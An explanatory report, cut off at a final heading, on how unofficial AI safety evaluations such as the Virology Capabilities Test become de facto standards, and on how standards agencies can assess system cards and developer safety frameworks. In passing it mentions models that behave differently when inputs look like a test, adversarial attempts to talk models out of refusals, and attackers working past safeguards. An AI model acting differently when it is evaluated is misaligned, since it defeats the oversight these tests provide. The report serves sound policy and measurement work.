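# How unofficial AI safety tests become standards, and what national standards agencies can do about them

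## Standards, standards bodies and AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation is a procedure for gathering evidence about whether an AI system's abilities or behavior could lead to harm. For example, testers might check whether a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which generates text from written instructions) can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Companies that build AI models run these evaluations before releasing them. Government testing units and independent firms also run evaluations, and all of these groups increasingly base decisions on the results.

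Standards bodies have approved few of the AI safety tests in use. Most spread because one developer or research group published a test and others adopted it. In early 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments on a draft guide to testing language models. It wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". National standards agencies, the bodies with a public mandate for standards or measurement, therefore face tests that already work as standards without official approval.

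### What counts as a standard

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, define "standard" in Guide 2, their common vocabulary for standardisation. To count as one, a document needs both consensus and the approval of a recognised body. It sets out rules, advice or required features for an activity or for what the activity produces. It must be meant for common and repeated use and aim to bring the best achievable order to its field. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interested party, but it does not require unanimity. A formal standard is a document that meets this definition after set stages of drafting, comment and voting.

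A de facto standard is a practice that most of a field follows even though no recognised body has approved it. It can become a standard without anyone deciding that it should.

Guidelines are easy to confuse with standards because standards agencies write many of both. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide presentation for people new to the subject, uses the ISO definition to separate standards from the voluntary guidelines that NIST and other agencies regularly produce. A guideline is advice that an organisation can issue without anyone else's agreement, though it may consult widely. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline in this sense, though standards committees have since cited it in formal standards.

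Companies can also adopt a voluntary code, a set of commitments they have no legal duty to accept. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A legal rule differs from all of these because a court or regulator can enforce it. Standards for phone chargers have taken each of these forms.

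| Kind | Where it comes from | Phone chargers as an example |
|---|---|---|
| De facto standard | The repeated choices of makers and users | Most makers fit the same plug because customers already own the cable |
| Guideline | One organisation's advice | A consumer agency advises buyers on which charger to choose |
| Voluntary code | Promises by companies | In 2009 phone makers promised the European Commission a common charger |
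| Formal standard | A consensus procedure in a recognised body | In 2016 the IEC published a standard for the USB-C plug |
| Legal rule | A legislature or regulator | Since December 2024 new phones sold in the EU must have a USB-C port |

One practice can fall into several of these categories at once. An industry group designed the USB-C plug, the IEC then approved it, and EU lawmakers later made it compulsory. Formal standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding.

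### Who writes standards and who measures

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for most fields, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes them for electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. Their joint committee for information technology has a subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, that writes their AI standards. The best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company can meet this standard without running any particular test for dangerous capabilities.

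According to a NIST presentation, SC 42 is working with the software-testing committee on a series of documents on AI testing, numbered 42119, which includes two parts on adversarial testing. In the same presentation, NIST describes AI standards as trailing the technology. It ranks testing methods and metrics among the topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation. Many common safety tests, however, consist of datasets, and NIST considers that test datasets need more scientific work before they are standardised.

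In Europe, CEN develops standards for most fields and CENELEC develops the electrotechnical ones. Their members are also national bodies, which must adopt each European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the United Kingdom's national member of all four organisations. It publishes British Standards and sends British delegates to the international committees. Its American counterpart, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation that holds the US membership of ISO and houses the US committee for IEC. ANSI accredits the American organisations that write standards but does not write standards itself.

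NIST is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce and has no vote in ISO. American companies, universities, government agencies and others work out the US position together, and NIST describes government agencies in its own presentation as one set of stakeholders among many. NIST does research before standardisation starts, lends experts to the committees that draft standards, and helps organisations apply the finished standards. It also coordinates federal agencies' AI standards work through an interagency committee that it chairs.

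The difference matters to anyone who wants to turn a common test into a formal standard. BSI can start a national standard or, as a member of ISO, propose an international one. NIST has to persuade the other American participants first. But it can publish a guideline whenever it likes, backed by its reputation for measurement, and developers may adopt it long before any committee votes.

AI institutes, which are newer, are government units that test advanced AI models but cannot approve formal standards. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested models before their release and published open-source software for running evaluations. Since November 2024 the institutes have had an international network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the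 United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that UK AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Ten members agreed on the text, which gives it weight, but it is a guideline from a group that is not a recognised standards body.

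### The three names of the US institute

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The newest name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Older documents keep the earlier names, so anyone tracing the institute's work has to search under all three.

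"Super Intelligence" entered the name after Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. He told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

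The new term covers the same things as the old one, because the order uses the existing definition of artificial intelligence in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. An email spam filter would qualify. AI companies and researchers use "superintelligence", as one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability in virtually every field, and a reader who brings that meaning to a NIST document will misread it. Existing legal definitions stand for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). NIST uses both terms. Its news page lists a draft on "SI-Driven Uplift" alongside another publication with "Artificial Intelligence" in the title.

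According to NIST's page for the center, CAISI's mandate is to serve as the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for back doors, and it works with other NIST staff on guidelines and voluntary standards. It also represents US interests abroad by opposing foreign regulations that it considers burdensome to American technology. That last task is in tension with the others, since foreign regulators are among the likely users of its measurements.

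According to ABC News, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still issues guidance, including the draft on uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027.

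### What an evaluation consists of

Every evaluation starts with tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or requests that a model ought to refuse. Testers choose the tasks' subject, difficulty and number, and each choice limits what the result can show.

The testers must then decide how to prompt and equip the model. They write the instructions, decide whether the model may use tools such as a web browser, and set the reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. They also decide whether to leave on the developer's safeguards, which make the model refuse dangerous requests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities when run by different hosting companies. Adjusting all this until a model shows what it can really do is called capability elicitation. Testers who neglect it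 can report that a model lacks an ability it actually has.

The testers then score the answers. A program can check multiple-choice answers, but longer answers need either people with a written marking scheme or a second language model that acts as the judge. If the testers use a judge model, they should compare a sample of its marks with human ones. They also need a rule for combining the marks into one number, such as the average, or the share of tasks that the tested model solves at least once in several attempts.

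The last step is interpreting the score. For example, someone has to judge whether a model that answers 70 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly would be useful to an amateur who wants to grow a virus. That judgement depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and on comparisons, for instance with the scores of human experts. Interpretation is also harder because some models behave differently when the input contains signs of a test. NAAIMES places the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guidance, so two testers could follow the guidance faithfully and still draw opposite conclusions about whether a model is safe to release.

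The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The Network's glossary defines it as a set of tasks that testers present to a model, with a note that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. The wider sense suits a standards agency better, because a standard that specified only the tasks would leave most of the procedure undefined.

### The main kinds of evaluation

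A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers can easily repeat it and use it to compare many models, which helps explain why benchmarks spread so readily between developers. Its weakness is that it favours tasks that a machine can mark.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers attack the system, for example by trying to talk a model out of its refusals or to find an input that makes it leak private data. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded.

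In an agent task, testers give a model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server, and let it take many steps without help. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The result depends on both the model and the surrounding software that passes it information and carries out its commands.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. One group attempts the task with the model's help while another uses only ordinary means such as an internet search, and the researchers compare the results. This kind of study comes closest to measuring what most worries governments, whether AI makes a would-be attacker more capable, but it takes far more time and money than a benchmark.

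The Network's guidance covers automated evaluations, which are mostly benchmarks, and leaves the other three kinds to later publications or other organisations' documents.

### One benchmark, two scores

An invented example shows how much the settings matter. Suppose two teams run a benchmark of 100 computer-security tasks on the same model. The model always solves 40 of the tasks, solves another 40 in one attempt out of four on average, and never solves the remaining 20.

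Team A leaves the safeguards on and allows one attempt at each task. The model refuses 10 of the 40 tasks that it could have solved, and Team A counts these as failures, which leaves 30 successes. The model also solves a quarter of the 40 harder tasks on average, which adds 10 successes and brings the score to 40 per cent.

Team B switches the safeguards off, allows four attempts, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model now solves all 40 of the easier tasks. On each harder task, the chance that all four attempts fail is (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32, if the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 0.68, which adds 27 of the 40 harder tasks and brings the score to 67 per cent.

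Refusals account for 10 points of the gap and extra attempts for the other 17. Suppose the developer has promised additional protections for any model that scores above 50 per cent. It would have to add them if it used Team B's figure but not if it used Team A's.

Neither team made a mistake. Team A estimated what an ordinary user gets from a single request. Team B came nearer to estimating what a persistent attacker gets after finding a way round the safeguards, provided the attacker can tell a working answer from a broken one. That is often easy in computer security, because the attacker can see whether the break-in worked. But someone with four conflicting sets of laboratory instructions may have no quick way to find out which is right. In that case, Team B's scoring rule would overstate the danger. NAAIMES therefore asks testers to record, along with the score, the safeguards, the reasoning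 effort, the host, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

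## Finding which tests have become the common practice

A standards agency that wants to improve on common practice first has to find out what that practice is. Nobody voted on it, so there are no minutes to consult. The best evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, because they name the tests each developer ran. By comparing several cards, an agency can see which tests recur. It also needs to find out why, since developers may use a test because they think it is good or because it was the easiest to run.

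### How a test spreads

Developers often judge a new model's risk by comparing it with older models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body for leading AI developers, calls this a relative capability assessment. In biology, for example, a developer may check whether a new model scores consistently lower than one it has already judged safe enough to release. The comparison works only if the developer runs the same test on both models, so every published score gives the next developer a reason to use that test.

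For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the new model Beam, places Beam among the highest-scoring models on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The VCT is a set of questions about practical laboratory problems in virology. Beam's developer could make that claim only because other models had already been tested on it.

Shared software can also determine which tests become common. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. An Inspect task has three parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that prompts the model and may give it tools, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Once someone has written a benchmark in this form, another team can run it on a different model with a single command. A related collection, Inspect Evals, has ready-made versions of many published benchmarks. They include LAB-Bench, which tests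 practical biology research skills, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests knowledge that could be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

A team that downloads a test also gets its prompts and marking rules, and will probably keep them unless it has a reason not to. Results are easier to compare when teams use the same prompts and rules. But if the default prompt doesn't bring out everything a model can do, every team that keeps it will underestimate its model in the same way.

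Specialist evaluators carry tests from one developer to another. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tests models for several companies before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an OpenAI model tested with the VCT, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and a test called World-Class Bio. SecureBio also ran the VCT, the MBCT and a test of knowledge about human pathogens on another unreleased model, which scored higher on the VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested. An evaluator can rank models this way only if it gives each one the same test, so it has good reason to reuse its tests with the next developer.

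Lists and official documents add to a test's standing. The Frontier Model Forum named LAB-Bench and WMDP as commonly used benchmarks for biological capabilities, and a developer new to the field could reasonably start with them. Governments may spread a test less directly. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A minister who repeats that finding relies on the tests behind it, perhaps without knowing which tests they were.

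Laws can have a similar effect. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. As long as no formal standard provides those protocols, the tests that other developers already use are the obvious candidates.

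### A procedure for counting

An agency can find out which tests are in common use with a few weeks of careful reading.

1. Choose one risk area and take the latest system card from each of four to six developers. Save a dated copy, because developers edit cards after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) changed on three separate days in its first month, in one case to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured test.
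2. List every test that the card names in that area. Include exercises with human participants, which are easy to miss because they often have no proper name.
3. Match tests that appear under different names. Anthropic uses "multimodal virology" as a label for the VCT. The Beam report spells out HPCT as "Human Pathogen Capabilities Test", while SecureBio has also written "Human Pathology Capabilities Test".
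4. For each test, record who built it, how many questions it had, which version of the model took it and whether the safeguards were on. Record the reasoning effort and the number of attempts, who ran the test, and what decision rested on the result. Leave a gap where the card gives no answer.
5. Count developers, since one developer may publish many documents. Keep one count of those that use a test with a given name and another of those that follow the same procedure.
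6. Repeat the count with cards that are a year older, to see which tests are gaining ground and which are fading.

The fourth step usually leaves many gaps. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined what readers need to check different kinds of safety claim. They concluded that developers who claim that outside experts found no dangerous uplift almost never publish the protocol or explain the threshold. They also cited the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave the sector an average of 40 points out of 100. According to the index, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test questions. An agency should therefore expect to write to developers and evaluators for the missing details.

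### The count for biological risk

The count below covers four documents from 2026: Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the Beam report and SecureBio's two reports on unreleased models. This sample is smaller than the procedure calls for. The first two documents come from developers, while SecureBio's reports cover only its own testing. Together the documents involve at least three developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and the maker of Beam. The figures are minimums, since a developer may have run tests that these documents do not mention.

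| Test | Documents (of 4) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 4 | All four |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 2 | Beam; SecureBio's second model |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol; SecureBio's second model |
| World-Class Bio | 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Long-form virology tasks | 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
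| RNA sequence modelling and design | 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Prediction of how virus shells (AAV capsids) function | 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Red-teaming by experts and non-experts | 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Tabletop exercise with biologists | 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |

Of the ten tests, only the VCT appears in all four documents. Two others appear in two documents each, and the remaining seven appear in one. This count overstates how widely the VCT is used, because SecureBio helped to build it and also wrote two of the four documents, and an evaluator will naturally run its own test. The two developers' own reports are better evidence, and both include the VCT.

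SecureBio contributed to at least five of the eight automated tests in the table, so biological testing has a common supplier as well as a common test. An agency that wanted to change how developers test for this risk could start by talking to SecureBio.

Anthropic's card also shows what decisions the tests inform. The company's safety framework, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

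The VCT is relevant to the first threshold, CB-1. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities and protects them accordingly, so another high score would change little. CB-2 is still an open question, as MCNAIR notes in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision. To assess it, Anthropic relied on tests that appear nowhere else in the table. In the RNA task, for example, it compared the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

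The tabletop exercise gave five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a language model expert, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert was likely to catch.

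These judgements rest on a body of evidence, not a single score. In June 2026 Anthropic described the same decision about the earlier Mythos 5 as much less clear than for previous models. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that readers could not tell what result would have triggered it. Without a stated cut-off, an agency can record that a developer considered a test but cannot work out how much the test counted.

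Tests also drop out of use. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered seven automated biology tests: long-form virology, multimodal virology, bioweapons knowledge, DNA synthesis screening evasion, LAB-Bench, creative biology and short computational biology tasks. Only three of the seven were in the test portfolio for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic plans to retire the DNA synthesis screening test too. The four dropped tests included LAB-Bench, one of the two biology benchmarks on the Frontier Model Forum's list. An agency that based guidance on the list would have chosen a test that at least one leading developer had stopped reporting.

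### The Virology Capabilities Test from first paper to wide use

Jasper Götting and colleagues from SecureBio, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and other institutions published the first paper on the VCT in April 2025. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to the test, which had 322 questions, many with images, about problems that come up in practical laboratory work. Götting and his colleagues wanted to cover knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab and seldom find in a textbook.

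Götting and colleagues gave virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The experts' low average partly reflects the marking. In a multiple-response question, the respondent has to select all the correct statements, and one error loses the whole point. If a virologist has an independent 75 per cent chance of judging each of five statements correctly, the probability of getting the whole question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. An expert with a fairly good grasp of the subject could therefore score in the low twenties.

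Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025 and included the VCT, a multimodal virology test. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Within about a month of its first paper, the VCT had become part of the evidence for a major release decision, along with many other pieces of evidence, including trials with human participants.

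OpenAI later gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio's tests included the VCT. By September 2026 Anthropic had updated its VCT software to control how much newer models reason before they answer. Beam's developer reported a VCT score in November.

Several features probably helped the test spread. It came with a human comparison, which lets a developer or journalist say that a model outperforms virologists. The first scores left room for improvement, so the test could still distinguish between later models. A program can mark it cheaply, and SecureBio could run it for developers that did not want to set it up themselves. None of these features shows that a high score means a model is dangerous.

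### One name, several procedures

Developers that report a VCT score have not necessarily given their models the same test. The VCT had 322 questions in the first paper, but the Beam report gives the full benchmark as 279. Beam's developer left out 172 of those because they require images. That leaves 107 questions, or 38 per cent of the benchmark, and the report warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. Anthropic, by contrast, uses the VCT to find out how well a model handles virology questions with images.

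The smaller set also gives less precise scores. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 or 10 percentage points with 107 questions and about 6 points with 279. Two models that score five points apart on the text-only questions may be equally good at virology.

Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions on some of its biology tests, so it calculates corrected scores. Suppose a model refuses 35 questions out of 100 and answers 39 of the other 65 correctly. Its raw score is 39 per cent, but if the correction leaves out the refusals, its score rises to 60 per cent. If the model refused 90 questions, the corrected score would depend on only ten, which might well be the most harmless ones.

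Testers can avoid most refusals by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. SecureBio tested one alongside the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI expected to release. Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, though it still occasionally refused. Scores from helpful-only versions are closer to what an attacker could achieve after breaking the safeguards, but the public never uses those versions.

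Even a single developer's results may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores with those in earlier cards, because the datasets, marking and policies behind them change. Anthropic judged that its updated VCT software gives results equivalent to the old version's, but an agency would want to see results from both versions on the same model.

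The VCT therefore does much worse on the second count, for shared procedures. All four documents use the name, but only SecureBio's two reports are likely to share most of a procedure, because the same organisation ran both tests. An agency that wanted a quick improvement could keep the existing questions and ask developers to agree on which of them to include, which version of the model to test and how to treat refusals.

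### Authority without consensus

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations have the unearned authority of formal standards. They start from a NIST definition of "standard" which, like ISO's, is based on consensus. In most fields, people first agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. In AI, the tests came first, and companies and governments began to treat them as if they were based on an agreed standard.

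According to Abdu and Jacobs, talking about evaluations in this way makes them seem neutral, expert and valid for everyone, although nobody has followed the procedures that would justify such confidence. Decisions about acceptable risk then move from regulators to test makers, and from specialists in fields such as privacy or consumer protection to AI experts. Because there are many tests and little agreement on which to use, companies can also choose the ones that suit them. Abdu and Jacobs cite as an example the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks and describes them as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

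The VCT became common without a vote by any standards body. Anthropic could change its own version of the test and retire the DNA test without asking anyone else. Changing or withdrawing a formal standard would take a committee, and people who disagreed could object. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

The argument about expertise applies less well to biology, where experts have helped design the tests. Virologists wrote and reviewed the VCT's questions, and Anthropic's red-teaming panel included specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. The criticism is strongest when applied to interpreting the results, because AI companies still decide what they mean for a release.

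Judging by the count, Abdu and Jacobs also seem to overstate the lack of agreement, at least for biological risk. Developers have converged on the VCT, and a company that left it out could now expect to be asked why. But developers can still choose among versions, settings and ways of handling refusals, which lets them present a model favourably without dropping the test.

As for borrowed authority, the reports themselves make fairly modest claims. Beam's developer says the VCT measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Anthropic admits it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the CB-1 threshold. If people exaggerate what the tests prove, they probably do so elsewhere, in speeches, advertising or legislation. Counting system cards would not reveal this, so an agency would also need to look at how politicians and companies quote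 the scores.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think that turning today's tests into formal standards would solve the problem, because it could give the tests even more authority while leaving the political choices in them hidden. They want the standards to be agreed first, through a procedure that represents the public as well as industry, and the tests to be written afterward. For virology, people outside the AI companies would have to help decide how much assistance a model may give before experts choose the questions to measure it.

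## Reading the voluntary codes of companies and governments

System cards show which tests a developer ran on a model, and its safety framework sets out what it had promised to do with the results. Governments have also agreed voluntary codes with groups of developers. Some of these documents are detailed enough that an agency could turn parts of them into guidance with light editing, but others contain no procedures that a tester could carry out.

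### Five questions for a code

A code can work as a standard only if people who did not write it could apply it and reach the same result as those who did. An agency can check this by looking for answers to five questions.

1. What must the developer test? "Serious risks" is too vague for a tester, while "help with making a known biological weapon" is a start.
2. When must it test? The answer may be a fixed interval or an event, such as the release of a model.
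3. What result counts as bad? The threshold can be a number or a description, but two testers should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it.
4. Who runs the test, and who decides what the result means?
5. What must the developer do after a bad result?

The strength of a promise also depends on its verb. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, Zhu (2026) ranks promises from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations. A developer that says it "may" commission an outside test can choose not to without breaking its promise.

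Microsoft's 2025 framework answers most of the five questions. Microsoft tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, for offensive cyber abilities and for advanced autonomy, and it repeats the tests at least every six months. It rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical. Senior executives are responsible for the risks. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

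The weak point in Microsoft's code is its threshold for a "high" rating. A model qualifies if, for example, it gives someone with a science education "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known weapon. Microsoft does not define "meaningful", so two competent testers could rate the same model differently.

### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

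A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary safeguards in place and publish frameworks explaining how. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies. Four more companies signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025).

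The signatories had agreed to publish before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, and the deadline seems to have worked. Naver and Magic published in mid-2024, and Zhu's list of versions shows that seven more companies published between 3 and 17 February 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia. That brought the total to twelve, which had not changed when Zhu compiled his collection in September 2026.

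The other eight signatories did less. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. None of the twelve publishers is Chinese, so the safety framework is a de facto standard among leading American developers and a few others, but not worldwide. It has also gained legal force, because the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require large developers to have one.

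### What the frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. Most of them correspond to one of the five questions.

| Question | Element | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| What result is bad? | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| How to test? | Methods for bringing out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| When? | Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Who? | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
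| What follows? | Safeguards on the deployed model | 12 |
| What follows? | Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| What follows? | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| What follows? | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| How does the code change? | A process for updating the framework | 12 |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

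All twelve developers describe safeguards and oversight, but only seven explain how they will ensure that a test reveals everything a model can do. Agreement is therefore weakest on the part that measurement agencies know best. METR also counts leniently, crediting a framework with an element even when the developer only states an intention.

There is more agreement on which dangers to test for. According to METR's summaries, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons. Ten cover cyberattacks, and Cohere's covers malware. Six cover AI that speeds up AI research.

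### Similar thresholds, different results

The same model can be rated differently under frameworks that cover the same danger. The versions that METR compared in December 2025 measured biological risk against different baselines. A model met OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It met Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

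Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, but three rival models already on the market can do it equally well. The new model crosses OpenAI's threshold, because nobody had such help in 2021. It arguably does not cross Meta's, because it enables nothing unique. It passes xAI's test if it refuses 96 of 100 restricted questions, regardless of its underlying ability. xAI's threshold is the easiest to check, but because it measures only the safeguards, it gives little information about what an attacker could do after getting past them.

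A baseline that includes rivals' models also changes over time. Each release makes the next equally dangerous model look less unusual, so a developer could follow its framework faithfully while the total risk grew. A fixed baseline such as 2021 avoids this problem, but testers will find it increasingly hard to recreate 2021 conditions for a comparison group.

The frameworks also differ on what a company will do after a bad result. G42 states that it must pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Google DeepMind can treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

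The company nearly always makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outside testers usually take part only if the developer invites them.

### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much the twelve developers had promised. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers scored each developer from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. A promise that a developer "may" do something scored lower than a promise that it will.

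| Developer | Score | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared a young industry with others that have had decades of practice. They also scored documents rather than behaviour, so a careless company with a long framework could outscore a careful one with a short framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. Small differences in rank mean little. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

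The gaps that all twelve developers share are more informative than the ranking. None set a limit on how often attempts to get around its safeguards may succeed. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, as many other industries do.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer adopting the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. It would score 75 per cent for governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 per cent for analysing risks. An agency could therefore write a much better code on governance by combining passages that companies have already published, but it would have to develop much of the content on thresholds and risk tolerance itself.

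That method has a drawback, because the best passage on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

### Changes that developers do not announce

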